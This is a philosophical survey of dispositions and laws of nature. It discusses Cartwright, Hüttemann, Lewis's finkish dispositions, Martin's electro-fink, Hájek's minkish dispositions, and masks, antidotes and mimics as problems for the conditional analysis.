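# Capacities and dispositions: laws read as statements of what things tend to do when nothing interferes

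## Reading a law as a statement of what things are disposed to do

A disposition is a property that a thing has because of what it would, could or tends to do. Fragility is the standard example, and others include solubility, elasticity and electric charge. A glass can be fragile even if it never breaks. Dispositions matter to the philosophy of science because most laws of nature, taken as descriptions of what happens, have exceptions, and some rarely hold. One way to deal with these exceptions is to read a law as a statement of what things are disposed to do, since a thing can keep a disposition while something else prevents or alters its effect.

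Coulomb's law gives the electric force between two charged bodies as kq₁q₂/r², where q₁ and q₂ are the charges, r is the distance between the bodies and k is a constant. Like charges repel. Suppose two one-kilogram balls are at rest, far from everything else, and each has a positive charge of about 86 trillionths of a coulomb. If only the electric force acted, they would drift apart. They stay put because gravity pulls them together with equal force. Both forces weaken with the square of the distance, so they balance however far apart the balls are.

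Nancy Cartwright argues from mixed cases of this kind in *Do the Laws of Physics State the Facts?* (1983). Bodies with both mass and charge behave neither as Coulomb's law describes nor as the law of gravitation describes, and she adds that neither law is even approximately true. Inside an atom, where the electric force is far stronger than the gravitational one, her claim is right about the law of gravitation but too strong about Coulomb's law. The two balls show, though, that Coulomb's law can be just as inaccurate.

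The balls are a counterexample to the law if it means "all Fs do G" (all pairs of like-charged bodies move apart as the formula requires). But the law is still true if it means "all Fs are disposed to do G", because the balls have the disposition to move apart even though gravity offsets it.

A simpler repair would be to write the exception into the law: if no forces other than electric forces act, charged bodies behave as Coulomb's formula requires. Cartwright makes the same amendment to the law of gravitation and accepts that the result is true, but complains that it is hardly any use. The amended law covers only bodies on which a single kind of force acts, while physicists want the law mainly for bodies on which several kinds act.

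The amendment is an example of a ceteris paribus clause, from the Latin for "other things being equal". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) distinguishes comparative clauses, which hold other factors constant (a gas expands when heated if everything else stays the same), from exclusive clauses, which require disturbing factors to be absent (planets move in ellipses if no force but the Sun's acts on them). Exclusive clauses raise a problem. Nobody can list everything that might stop a bird from flying, so the clause in "birds can fly" has to exclude whatever might interfere, and the law then seems to amount to "birds can fly, except when they can't". In 1993 Marc Lange presented this as a dilemma in which the law is false without the clause and trivial with it.

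Hüttemann's *Ceteris Paribus Laws in Physics* (2014) avoids the dilemma by making the same substitution as for the two balls. It replaces "other things being equal, all As behave in such a way" with "all As are disposed to behave in such a way". The new statement needs no ceteris paribus clause, because every A has the disposition whether or not other things are present. Peter Lipton's *All Else Being Equal* (1999) had described the gain in similar terms, saying that a law that seemed to be about ideal conditions, which may never occur, is really about one real element in the complicated conditions that do occur.

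### Fragility and its parts

A disposition has a stimulus, the condition that triggers it, and a manifestation, the response that shows it. For fragility, the stimulus is roughly a blow and the manifestation is roughly a breakage, though twisting or shaking may also trigger it, and splintering may count as breaking. Charge has many such pairs, with one force for each combination of distance and neighbouring charge.

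The causal basis of a disposition is the property that, together with the stimulus, causes the manifestation. The basis of a glass's fragility is some feature of its molecular structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) points out that fragile things need not share a basis, because some owe their fragility to an irregular atomic structure and others to weak bonds between molecules. As far as experiments show, an electron has no parts, so its charge cannot be based on an arrangement of them. Philosophers disagree about whether the charge has some other basis.

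A property is intrinsic if exact duplicates under the same laws must share it whatever their surroundings, and extrinsic otherwise. David Lewis held that dispositions are intrinsic in this sense. The laws must be the same because a perfect copy of a fragile glass, under different laws, might bend under a hammer and spring back. Weight is a plausible exception to Lewis's thesis, since a body weighs less on the Moon without itself changing.

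Even fragility seems to need a ceteris paribus clause, because calling something fragile doesn't mean that it breaks whenever it is struck. Packing material can prevent the breakage (a mask), and one can imagine a device that toughens the glass at the instant the hammer arrives (a fink). So philosophers write "would break if struck under standard conditions". This brings back the threat of triviality, because standard conditions may turn out to be just those in which fragile things break. Reading laws as statements about dispositions therefore does not by itself remove the need for the clause.

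### What "would" means

"The glass would break if something struck it" is a counterfactual conditional, a claim about what would happen in a situation that may never arise. On the most popular account, which Lewis and Robert Stalnaker developed around 1970, such a conditional is true if its then-part holds in all the possible situations where its if-part holds and which otherwise differ as little as possible from the actual one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) illustrates this with a glass that someone might have dropped. Situations in which bubble wrap suddenly appears around it, or a wizard makes it indestructible, differ too much from the actual one to count.

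Adding a condition to the antecedent of a conditional can therefore reverse its consequent. For an ordinary glass on a table, it is true that if something struck the glass, it would break, because in the nearest situations where it is struck there is no padding, and it breaks. It is also true that if something struck the glass while thick padding surrounded it, it would stay whole. Situations with both a blow and padding are further from the actual one, and in the nearest of them the glass survives. The two conditionals are consistent because each concerns a different set of situations. A case in which padding saves a glass therefore does not refute the claim that this glass, here on the table, would break if struck.

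Some philosophers and linguists defend an older, strict analysis, on which a conditional concerns every situation that the speakers treat as relevant. They explain the pair by a change of context, in which mentioning padding makes padded situations relevant. The pair sounds wrong in reverse order, which is some evidence for this explanation. If a speaker says first that a padded glass would survive and then that the glass would break if struck, a listener will want to object. The dispute is open, but on either account a speaker can properly assert the plain conditional and then the one with the exception.

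It is still hard to say which facts to hold fixed. Nelson Goodman's 1947 example was a match that nobody strikes. "If I had struck it, it would have lit" takes for granted that there is oxygen and that the match is dry, but it must not take for granted the fact that the match stays unlit. Goodman wanted to keep just the facts that would still hold if someone struck the match, and saw that this explains one counterfactual by another. Most theorists now appeal to context for help. The same difficulty arises for dispositions. If a glass is already in a padded box, the nearest situations in which it is struck are ones with padding, so the plain conditional "if it were struck, it would break" is false, yet few people would say that the glass has stopped being fragile.

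### Two ways to survive interference

When philosophers say that a disposition survives interference, they sometimes mean only that the thing still has it, which we can call survival as possession. The glass in the box has the same molecular structure as before and would break if someone took it out and hit it, but while it stays in the box its fragility may make no difference to anything that happens. At other times they make the stronger claim that the disposition still contributes to a mixed outcome, which we can call survival as contribution. The two balls do not move apart, but their charge is the reason they do not fall together, and they would do so if someone drained it away.

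John Stuart Mill wrote in 1843 that when one force drives a body north and another drives it east, neither cause defeats the other and "both have their full effect". Cartwright answers that a body travelling north-east has travelled neither due north nor due east. If equal forces pull it in opposite directions, it stays still, yet Mill's account implies that it has moved several feet to the left and several feet to the right. She also holds that only the resultant force exists in nature, and that the component forces appear only in our calculations.

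Contribution does not require Mill's picture, however. Hüttemann says that a disposition is partially manifest when it makes a difference to the behaviour of a compound, and he leaves it to a law of composition to fix what the difference is. He introduces no separate "component effects" between the disposition and the outcome. His example is the carbon monoxide molecule, which both rotates and vibrates. Quantum mechanics describes a system's energy by an operator called the Hamiltonian. Physicists write one Hamiltonian for a pure rotator and another for a pure oscillator, and in the simple model, which ignores interaction, they add the two:

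H(molecule) = H(rotation) + H(vibration)

Neither part behaves as it would alone. If either did, its own spectral lines would appear, but the only lines that appear belong to the whole molecule. The calculation still starts from how each part would behave on its own.

This answers an objection by John Earman and John Roberts, who asked in 1999 how citing a tendency could explain what actually happens if, for all we know, other tendencies dominate it. The objection is a good one when an explanation cites only the fact that something has a disposition. The boxed glass's fragility, for example, doesn't explain why the glass is intact. But the objection fails when an explanation cites what a disposition contributes to the outcome and a law of composition specifies how much each disposition adds. Much of the credit that dispositions get for explaining things in physics belongs to those laws of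 composition.

### Where the reading comes from, and what it owes

The idea goes back at least to Aristotle, who called such properties *dunameis*, powers. Locke also wrote of powers, while Hume thought the distinction between a power and its exercise baseless. Mill, officially a follower of Hume on causation, nonetheless held that because other causes can counteract any causal law, we must state such laws in words "affirmative of tendencies only, and not of actual results". Elizabeth Anscombe and Peter Geach objected in 1961 that Mill could not consistently appeal to tendencies if causation is only constant conjunction. Christoph Schmidt-Petri, in *Nancy Cartwright's Philosophy of Science*, edited by Hartmann, Hoefer and Bovens (2008), replies that Mill was making a point about wording. Mill spoke of tendencies where causes acting together give the same result as the same causes acting in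 turn, as when a stream fills a reservoir while a drain empties it at the same rate. He did not use the word for chemical combination, where the joint result bears no such relation to the separate ones. If that is right, Mill gives less support to belief in real powers than Cartwright supposed. The twentieth-century discussion started from the simple conditional analysis of Gilbert Ryle (1949) and Goodman (1954), on which a thing is disposed to respond to a stimulus if and only if it would respond were the stimulus to occur. Goodman had found dispositions "ethereal" compared with size and shape, and the analysis seemed to offer a way to remove the mystery.

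Anyone who adopts the dispositional reading needs to explain how laws read this way can be true, how observations can count for or against them, and how they guide us in settings nobody has tried. Cartwright set much the same standard in 1983, and thought that no account of causal powers she knew made a very good start on meeting it.

Reading a law as a statement of dispositions seems to make it easy for the law to be true, perhaps too easy. Lipton saw that the old proviso, "when nothing interferes", may return in the disposition's stimulus. If interference is whatever stops the disposition from showing itself, the law is trivial again. Hüttemann's remedy is to make isolation the stimulus, meaning the absence of any other factor, interfering or not. This gives the law definite content but takes some care to apply. Two charged balls alone in the universe would still attract each other by gravity,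 so isolating the balls does not isolate their charge. One has to treat the electrical and gravitational sides of the pair as separate parts, much as Hüttemann treats the rotation and vibration of a single molecule, and the isolated case then exists only in calculation.

Observations can provide evidence about a case that never occurs, provided that someone can vary the disturbance. According to Newton's first law, a body stays at rest or in uniform straight motion unless forces compel it to change. Hüttemann invented a rival law, on which every body rotates unless forces compel it to change. A defender of either law can blame every exception on interfering forces. But when an experimenter weakens the magnetic field around a moving charged particle, its path gets closer to a straight line and shows no approach to rotation. Where nobody can weaken the disturbance, a theoretical calculation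 may serve instead. Astronomers cannot shrink the Sun, for example, but they can calculate how a comet would move as the Sun's mass went to zero. This calculation assumes Newton's second law and the law of gravitation, so it supports the first law only as far as those two laws are secure.

Varying the disturbance tests a law more strictly than explaining its exceptions one at a time. James Woodward noticed that if a law needed only an independent cause for each deviation, "all charged objects accelerate at n metres per second squared" would pass for any number n, because some electric field could always account for the deviation. Requiring the law also to predict correctly what happens as outside fields disappear rules out every value except n = 0.

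The reading is weakest as a guide to new settings. Knowing what each factor is disposed to do helps with a new mixture only if one also knows how the contributions combine. Forces combine by vector addition, but such a rule is unusual. Cartwright's example is flow in liquids. Fick's law of 1855 relates the diffusion of a substance to differences in its concentration. Uneven temperature also drives a flow, and physicists add a special term to Fick's law to account for it, but the term applies only to that combination. An engineering colleague of hers estimated that the methods of statistical mechanics then available could not handle 90 per cent of engineering systems. Hüttemann concedes that chemistry and biology probably lack strict laws of composition and would have to rely on local rules for how contributions add up.

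## Dispositions that vanish when tested

Anyone who reads a law as ascribing a disposition owes an account of what it is to have one. The shortest is Ryle and Goodman's simple conditional analysis, which David Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), states with the time made explicit:

x is disposed at time t to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x would give r were it to undergo s at t.

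The "if and only if" makes the conditional both necessary and sufficient for the disposition. Nothing has the disposition unless the conditional is true of it, and anything the conditional is true of has the disposition. A single counterexample to either claim refutes the analysis.

Words such as "fragile" and "live" don't specify a stimulus or a response, so the analysis does not apply to them directly. We first have to translate "the glass is fragile" into something like "the glass is disposed to break when struck", and then replace that with a conditional. Philosophers who agree that something has gone wrong often disagree about whether the translation or the conditional is at fault.

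### The electro-fink

C. B. Martin published his counterexamples to the analysis in 1994, long after they had become well known among philosophers. They use an imaginary machine called the electro-fink. Suppose that a wire is live if and only if it is disposed to conduct current when a conductor touches it. A dead wire is connected to the machine, which detects any contact and makes the wire live for as long as the contact lasts. Current would flow if a conductor touched the wire, so the conditional is true of the wire even while nothing is touching it. But the untouched wire is dead and so lacks the disposition, which shows that the conditional is not sufficient for the disposition.

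Martin then reverses what the machine does. The wire is now live, but the machine makes it dead the moment a conductor touches it. Contact would produce no current, so the conditional is false even though the untouched wire is live. The conditional is therefore not necessary for the wire to be live either. Lewis calls a disposition finkish if it would vanish immediately when tested, and he describes the dead wire in the first case as having a finkish lack of a disposition. In both cases, the test result is correct about the wire during the test but misleading about the wire beforehand.

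Martin pointed out that adding a ceteris paribus clause to the conditional makes the analysis circular, because the clause has to hold fixed the wire's being live, which is the disposition the analysis was meant to explain.

### Whether the fink can act in time

Lewis considers a critic who objects to Martin's assumption that the machine works instantaneously. The critic argues that if the machine needs any time at all, the live wire stays live for a moment after contact, so current flows during that moment and the conditional is true after all. If the machine needs no time, the case involves a kind of causation unlike anything in ordinary experience, and people's intuitions about it may not be very reliable.

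Perhaps the machine could detect an approaching conductor and switch the wire off before contact. Lewis thinks the critic can answer this. To work out what would happen if a conductor touched the wire at noon, we normally keep history up to noon as it actually was. Nothing actually approached the wire, so the machine would have had nothing to detect, and the wire would still be live at noon.

In his own answer, Lewis accepts the delay. Many dispositions take time to produce their response, because the stimulus only starts a process, such as the spread of tiny cracks or the build-up of charge, that must finish first. If the disposition disappears partway through, the process stops. Lewis therefore changes Martin's case in two ways. The machine reacts quickly instead of instantly, which makes it no stranger than a sensitive circuit breaker. The response is now a current strong and long-lasting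 enough to electrocute someone, rather than any flow of current. The wire is disposed to electrocute whoever touches it, yet anyone who touched it would survive, because the breaker would cut the current first. The disposition to start conducting is not finkish, since a little current would flow.

### The sorcerer's glass

A critic who accepts this timing can still deny that the wire was ever disposed to electrocute anyone. On this view, we should consider a thing's whole make-up, and if the thing would lose its tendency to respond as soon as the stimulus came, it is not disposed to respond. Lewis disagreed, but he also offered a case in which the protection comes entirely from outside the thing.

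Lewis imagines a sorcerer who takes a liking to a fragile glass. The sorcerer does nothing to it, but resolves that if it is ever struck, he will instantly cast a spell that toughens it and stops the breaking before it is complete. The glass would therefore survive a blow. Lewis compares it with an exact duplicate that nobody is guarding, and assumes that exact duplicates under the same laws have the same dispositions. The unguarded glass is disposed to break when struck and is not disposed to lose its fragility when struck. The same is therefore true of the guarded glass, and the disposition that protects it belongs to the sorcerer.

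The argument depends on the assumption about duplicates. Without it, someone could accept that the two glasses are physically identical but still hold that only the unguarded one is disposed to break when struck. Lewis admits that two attractive principles conflict in this case, and says the simple conditional analysis seems to him the weaker one.

Lewis supports the principle that dispositions are intrinsic with the example of Willie, a weakling and a pacifist with a very big brother who is neither. Anyone who picks on Willie will regret it, but Lewis attributes the disposition responsible to the brother. That seems right for the disposition to hurt people. But Lewis also calls Willie "a dangerous man to mess with", which is a natural thing to say and is true only because of his brother, so ordinary speech does not clearly support the principle. Lewis also accepts that if electrons turned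 out to repel each other only because of the state of some surrounding aether, he would have to say that they are not disposed to repel each other.

### Lewis's reformed analysis

Martin concluded from his cases that nobody can analyse dispositions in other terms. Lewis thought that a better conditional would do. He began with the causal basis, and observed that a disposition is finkish when its basis is. The guarded glass has a molecular structure that would join with a blow to cause breaking, but the sorcerer would remove the structure before it could finish the job. The reformed analysis therefore asks what would happen if the basis stayed:

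x is disposed at t to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x has at t some intrinsic property B such that, for some later time t′, if x underwent s at t and kept B until t′, then s and x's having B would together be an x-complete cause of x's giving r.

The thing must already have B at t, before any test. This excludes Martin's dead wire, which would acquire a suitable property only on contact. B must be intrinsic because otherwise two exact duplicates could differ in their dispositions, and having a big brother could count as the basis of one of Willie's dispositions.

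The thing must also keep B until t′, which is long enough for the process to finish. This clause deals with the guarded glass. If something struck the glass, it would lose its fragile structure, but if something struck it and it kept the structure, it would break. The two conditionals are consistent, like the earlier pair about padding. The clause also has a reason apart from the counterexample. Schlosser, in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* (2017), points out that a property can help to cause a response only while the thing has it. Anyone who explains dispositions by their causal bases was therefore already assuming that the basis lasts.

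The next requirement is that the property B and the stimulus cause the response. Suppose that a sorcerer would turn a tough blue glass brittle if anything struck it. If something struck this glass and it stayed blue, it would break, but its colour would not help cause the breaking, so the colour is not a basis for fragility.

Finally, the cause must be x-complete, meaning that it includes every intrinsic property of x that plays a part, though it may leave out events elsewhere. Lewis added this condition to handle things that have only part of a basis. Suppose a canister contains fuel but no oxygen, and a device would inject oxygen the moment anyone struck the canister. A blow would make it explode, and the fuel would be one of the causes. But the canister as it stands is not disposed to explode when struck, because it contains no oxygen, which the explosion needs.

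These clauses give the verdicts that Martin and Lewis wanted. If the electro-fink works by changing the wire's internal state, the wire on the reverse cycle is live because it has a state that, if it lasted, would join with the contact to make current flow. The dead wire lacks that state and so is not live, although it would conduct if a conductor touched it. The guarded glass is fragile because it has the right molecular structure. In Schlosser's example, a sorcerer would make a plastic cup breakable at the moment of impact. The cup is not fragile, because it does not yet have such a structure.

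The wire's internal state is harder to identify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests "having free electrons", but a dead copper wire has those too. A real circuit breaker disconnects the wire from its supply and leaves the metal unchanged. The lost connection is intrinsic only to the wire and the supply taken together, so in the realistic version of the case, the system they form is the better candidate for having the disposition.

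The analysis has to hold fixed a particular property of the glass and let the rest of the glass respond to the blow. Lewis therefore rejects a shorter formula, on which a glass is fragile if it would break when struck provided that its intrinsic character did not change. A glass whose intrinsic character did not change at all could not bend, vibrate or crack, so it would not break.

Considering the basis also reveals a case that the simple analysis cannot distinguish from ordinary fragility. Suppose a blow would remove one basis for a glass's fragility and instantly supply another. The glass would break, and it is fragile both before and during the blow, so the case is not a counterexample to the analysis. But the breaking would not manifest the fragility the glass had beforehand, because a different property would be responsible.

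### Defending the simple analysis

Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen reject the verdicts that the counterexamples require. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that a protected glass is not disposed to break when struck, but has the more specific disposition to break when struck in the absence of whatever protects it. Each disposition of the sorcerer's glass then matches its own conditional, since the glass would not break if struck, but would break if struck while the sorcerer was away. They treat Martin's dead wire similarly. With the electro-fink attached, the wire is disposed to conduct when touched, but not when touched in the machine's absence.

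In his 2006 version of the defence, Choi changes the translation of "fragile" to avoid the apparent implication that a glass stops being fragile when a sorcerer decides to protect it. He proposes that a fragile thing is one disposed to break in the usual direct way when something strikes it and no interferers are present. The protected glass meets this condition, so it is still fragile. Choi argues that, with this translation, the simple analysis handles the counterexamples as well as Lewis's does, without appealing to causal bases.

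The defence conflicts with the principle that duplicates have the same dispositions. It implies that, of two identical wires, the one connected to the electro-fink is disposed to conduct when touched and the other is not. This conflict is less damaging to Choi's version than it first seems. The guarded and unguarded glasses are both fragile in his sense, and they differ only in whether they are disposed to break when struck, with no exception made for interferers. Someone not already convinced that this latter disposition is intrinsic has little reason to object.

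Excluding interferers causes more trouble. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* points out that Choi needs a full list of the things that must be absent, and Choi concedes that providing one is hard. A general description could replace the list, but the obvious one, "anything that stops a fragile thing from breaking", uses fragility to explain fragility. Martin found the same circularity in the conditional's ceteris paribus clause, and here it occurs in the translation instead.

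Gundersen's defence relies on the meaning of the conditional to make the exclusion. He holds that "it would break if struck" requires only that blows typically lead to breaking in standard or sufficiently nearby environments. He thinks there is an objective standard for which environments count, but grants that it is hard to state. The same paper replies that if nobody specifies the standard, it is often unclear whether the conditional is true, and that specifying it risks referring back to the disposition. The charge of circularity is serious for anyone who hopes to replace talk of dispositions with talk of events and conditionals, but it matters much less to someone who only wants to use a conditional as a guide to which dispositions a thing has.

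### Achilles' heels

Manley and Wasserman, in *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008), object to any attempt to save the analysis by making the stimulus more specific, and their main examples contain no interferers. One way to make the stimulus more specific is to name the conditions in which fragile things typically break. Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* (2011), quotes the sort of conditional they have in mind, which specifies a drop on Earth, from exactly one metre, onto a surface of a stated hardness, through a substance about as dense as air.

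Their counterexample is a sturdy concrete block with one weak spot. The block withstands great force, but if it lands on a particular corner at just the right angle and with just the right force, a chain reaction breaks it. Such a drop need not be unusual for fragile things, so it might be the one the precise conditional describes. The conditional would then be true of the block, though nobody would call the block fragile. The reverse case is a delicate crystal glass that would survive one exact kind of drop but break in almost any other. A precise conditional about that one drop is false of the glass, even though the glass is fragile.

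Excluding finks does not help, because there are none to exclude. A defender might go back to the unspecific conditional "it would break if someone dropped it", which usually gives the right verdict on the block because most ways of dropping it miss the fatal corner. But suppose the block sits on a ledge so that, in the nearest situations in which it falls, it lands on that corner. The conditional is then true, though the block is no more fragile than before. Manley and Wasserman list this accidental closeness as a separate problem for conditional analyses. They conclude that no single conditional corresponds to a disposition, and propose looking at the proportion of cases in which the thing would respond.

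### Dispositions that might not show

Alan Hájek agrees with Choi about the sorcerer's glass but still thinks that the simple analysis is false. In *Minkish dispositions* (2016), he holds that the glass is fragile but not disposed to break when struck. Likewise, Martin's wire on the reverse cycle is live but not disposed to conduct when touched. If that is right, finks are counterexamples to the usual translation of words like "fragile" and "live" into phrases like "disposed to break when struck", but not to the conditional analysis of those phrases.

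One of Hájek's reasons is that the glass is receptive to the sorcerer's spells, as some glasses might not be, and so is disposed to turn sturdy when struck. But this is not enough to support his verdict, because an exact duplicate in a distant shop is equally receptive, and Hájek would presumably agree that it is disposed to break when struck. The two glasses differ only in whether a sorcerer is watching, so Hájek also needs his claim that dispositions depend partly on surroundings. His example is a match that is disposed to light in his kitchen, while an exact duplicate in a vacuum, he says, is not.

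Hájek's own counterexamples are minkish dispositions, which require no sorcerers or special machines. A thing has a minkish disposition (the "mi" comes from "might") if it is disposed to give a response to a stimulus but might not give it. He thinks most fragile glasses, and perhaps all, are like this.

One source of minkishness is chance. Suppose a glass has a 90 per cent chance of breaking if struck. It is fragile, but it might survive, and Hájek thinks this rules out the claim that it would break. But on Stalnaker's theory of conditionals, one can hold that either the glass would break or it would survive, even if nobody can find out which. Hájek therefore turns to a glass that is struck and survives by luck. On the standard theories, including Stalnaker's, "it would break if struck" is false of this glass. Yet the glass was fragile, which is why its survival was lucky.

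The other source is that "struck" covers many different blows. Suppose a glass is delicate except for a strong patch that makes up a tenth of it. The glass is fragile, but if something struck it, the blow might land on the patch and fail to break it. This case also defeats the amendment that a fragile thing is one that would probably break if struck. A blow to the patch would have almost no chance of breaking the glass, though a blow anywhere else would almost certainly break it. Since the blow might land on the patch, it is false that the chance of breaking would be high if something struck the glass.

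Choi is willing to accept that a thing disposed to break when struck could not possibly be struck without breaking. Hájek replies that hardly anything would then have the disposition, since quantum mechanics probably leaves even the most delicate glass some tiny chance of surviving. Hájek's position is more convincing, because people still call a wine glass fragile after it has survived a knock, and an analysis of what they mean should allow for that.

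The lucky glass is also a problem for Lewis's reformed analysis. One thing causes another only if both occur. The glass did not break, so no property of it joined with the blow to cause its breaking, and the analysis implies that it was not disposed to break when struck. The clause about keeping the basis does not help, because the glass kept its molecular structure throughout. Hájek adds that Lewis would have had difficulty answering this objection. Lewis believed that the world is full of chance, and wrote that in such a world conditionals that pick out one definite outcome are "flatly, determinately false". Elsewhere he argued that a glass could have some chance of surviving a blow even though it would not survive, and Hájek says that he cannot reconcile the two positions. The more lenient position might save Lewis's analysis for glasses that nobody strikes, but not for the glass that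 survived, because that glass met every condition in the analysis's if-part and still did not break.

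## Dispositions that are blocked: masks, antidotes and mimics

A well-packed glass survives a blow without changing, unlike the sorcerer's glass, which survives because a spell changes it. Johnston's *How To Speak of The Colors* (1992) describes a glass cup that breaks in three stages: a few bonds give way, the cup deforms, and then many more bonds give way and it shatters. A packing company finds a support that fits inside the cup and prevents the deformation, so the cup cannot reach the third stage.

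Johnston calls the packing a mask. A mask leaves the disposition and its causal basis in place but stops the process that leads from the stimulus to the manifestation. The packed cup is fragile but would not break if struck, so it is another counterexample to the simple conditional analysis. It is more ordinary than the electro-fink, since people pack fragile things every day.

### Antidotes

Alexander Bird described cases of the same kind in 1998 and called the interferer an antidote. *Antidotes all the way down?* (Bird 2004) restates the main one. A fatal poison is disposed to kill anyone who swallows it, but someone who has taken an antidote may survive it, because the antidote has changed their body so that the poison no longer has its usual effect. The antidote doesn't change the poison or the causal basis of its disposition to kill.

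Schrenk (2010), in *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism*, describes a pile of uranium above its critical mass, which is disposed to undergo a chain reaction. When radioactivity rises, a safety mechanism pushes boron rods into the pile, and the rods absorb the radiation that would keep the reaction going. The uranium's internal structure doesn't change, so the uranium is still disposed to chain-react. However, the amount of uranium that can sustain a reaction depends partly on what is nearby to absorb neutrons, so one could say that the rods put the pile below its critical mass and thereby remove the stimulus. The example is a clear case of a mask if we take the stimulus to be the gathering of a certain quantity of uranium in one place.

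A mask can act after the stimulus, as the boron rods do, or before it, as when a patient takes an antidote hours before the poison. Masks therefore differ from finks in what they act on, whatever their timing. Bird points out that a disposition's causal basis normally produces the manifestation together with some further conditions, usually in the surroundings. A fink removes the basis, whereas a mask, or antidote, disrupts the further conditions.

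The difference between masks and finks matters for predicting what happens next. If someone unwraps a glass that has survived a fall in bubble wrap, the next fall will probably break it. A glass that the sorcerer has toughened will survive the next fall too, unless he reverses the spell. In *On dispositional masks*, Turyn uses this point against Alexander Gebharter and Florian Fischer, who in 2019 treated finks as one kind of mask.

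Some cases are hard to classify, however. Toby Handfield's *Unfinkable dispositions* (2008) counts a person who would douse a flammable object before it could catch fire as a fink, because the water would remove the causal basis of the object's flammability. But if the object is a log and the basis is the chemistry of the wood, the water does not remove the basis and is a mask. The classification depends on whether dryness is part of the basis or a further condition.

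### Why keeping the basis does not help

Lewis's reformed analysis deals with finks by asking what would happen if an object kept the causal basis of its disposition for long enough. The analysis goes wrong when applied to the packed cup.

The cup has an intrinsic molecular structure, B, before anything strikes it. Suppose that something strikes the cup and that the cup keeps B until some later time, as late as we like. In the nearest situations of this kind, the packing is still inside the cup, because it is there already and nothing in the supposition removes it. The cup therefore does not deform or break, so the blow and B do not cause it to break. The same holds for every other intrinsic property of the cup, so the analysis implies that the packed cup is not disposed to break when struck.

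Lewis's clause works for the sorcerer's glass because supposing that the glass keeps its structure means supposing that the sorcerer fails to act. The packed cup, the poison and the uranium would keep their structure anyway, so the clause adds no new supposition in those cases. In Bird's terms, the clause ensures that the basis remains but not that the further conditions do.

### Mimics

A mimic produces the manifestation in a thing that lacks the disposition. Lewis's example in *Finkish Dispositions*, which he credits more or less to Daniel Nolan, is the Hater of Styrofoam. A styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when something strikes it. The Hater cannot bear the sound, and whenever he hears it he tears the dish apart. A dish within his earshot would therefore end up broken if something struck it, although styrofoam dishes are not fragile. In a similar case from Johnston, an angel has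 decided to shatter a gold chalice when someone drops it, because he finds it so garish.

The Hater is a problem for both the simple and the reformed analysis. The dish's microstructure is intrinsic, the dish would keep it throughout the process, and the microstructure would help cause the breaking by producing the sound that brings the Hater. The reformed analysis therefore implies that the dish is disposed to break when struck, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

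Philosophers who accept all of these counterexamples give the following verdicts. The last three columns describe what happens, or would happen, when the stimulus occurs.

| Case | Disposition present beforehand? | Causal basis retained? | Manifestation occurs? | Simple conditional true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary glass | Yes | Yes, until it breaks | Yes | Yes |
| Fink that removes a disposition (sorcerer's glass) | Yes | No | No | No |
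| Fink that gives a disposition (dead wire) | No | None beforehand; the fink supplies one | Yes | Yes |
| Mask (packed cup) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Mimic (styrofoam dish) | No | None to retain | Yes | Yes |

Johnston adds a case the table does not cover. A cup is fragile, but a deranged guardian angel has decided to break it if anything strikes it, by a method that has nothing to do with its fragility. The conditional is true, since the cup would break if struck, but the breaking would not manifest its fragility. A test can therefore correctly indicate that an object has a disposition but mislead us about why the object behaved as it did.

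### Lewis's replies

Lewis thought that we learn nothing about dispositions in general from masks and mimics. To analyse a word like "poisonous", we first translate it into a disposition to give a certain response to a certain stimulus, and then analyse that disposition with a conditional. He thought masks and mimics reveal mistakes only in the first step.

The correction for masks is to specify the stimulus more fully. A poison is a substance disposed to kill if someone swallows it without its antidote. A patient who has taken the antidote never receives that stimulus, so his survival is not a counterexample. Lewis suggested that his disagreement with Johnston might be only about "styles of book-keeping". He observed that even someone who believes in masks will want to say that the poison also has this more fully specified disposition.

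Bird and Johnston will probably agree that the poison is disposed to kill if swallowed without an antidote, but that does not save Lewis's reformed analysis. They can still say that the poison is also disposed to kill if swallowed, and the analysis implies that it lacks this disposition when an antidote is working. Lewis needs a reason to accept that result, and his own premise that dispositions are intrinsic is a reason to reject it.

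Suppose an exact duplicate of the packed cup stands unpacked on a shelf. The reformed analysis implies that the duplicate is disposed to break when struck and that the packed cup is not. But if exact duplicates under the same laws have the same dispositions, the packed cup has this disposition too. Lewis required the basis to be intrinsic in order to make dispositions intrinsic. Masks show that this requirement is not enough, because the conditional about the basis can be true in one setting and false in another.

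Lewis used the premise about duplicates to argue that the sorcerer's glass is disposed to break, so he cannot easily drop that premise when the interference comes from packing. Sungho Choi's *Improving Bird's antidotes* (2003) argues that Lewis's two-step method answers Bird's cases as they stand, but that they succeed as counterexamples once we add that dispositions are intrinsic. A defender of Lewis could give up the premise, but would then lose Lewis's best argument that finks refute the simple analysis.

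To handle mimics, Lewis instead specifies the response more precisely. Fragile things usually break by a certain "direct and standard process", and "fragile" refers to breaking in that way. The dish near the Hater is disposed to end up broken if struck, but not by that process. Lewis is unsure whether calling the dish fragile would be false or merely misleading.

He did not think that every dispositional word carries this requirement. In his slightly simplified account, HIV weakens the body's defences, and other pathogens then kill the patient. These pathogens have the same role as the Hater, yet everyone calls HIV a lethal virus. The example supports his claim that how direct the process must be depends on the particular word.

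The correction explains well enough why "fragile" is the wrong word for the dish. But Lewis must still say that a dish within the Hater's earshot is disposed to end up broken and a duplicate out of earshot is not, which again conflicts with the premise about duplicates. This is also hard to reconcile with Lewis's verdict on Willie. If the disposition to hurt people who bother Willie belongs to his brother, the disposition to destroy noisy dishes should belong to the Hater.

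### A clause for "if nothing interferes"

The obvious way to keep a conditional analysis is to add that nothing interferes. A thing is then disposed to respond to a stimulus if and only if it would respond were the stimulus to occur and nothing interfered. The added clause must either list the interferers or describe them in general terms, and both options have difficulties.

One could start to list the antidotes that must be absent. Arsenic, for example, is disposed to kill if someone swallows it and does not take the antidote dimercaprol. But there may be other antidotes, including undiscovered ones, and Schrenk reports that for Martin and Bird the list may be infinite. People cannot have an endless list in mind when they call something poisonous.

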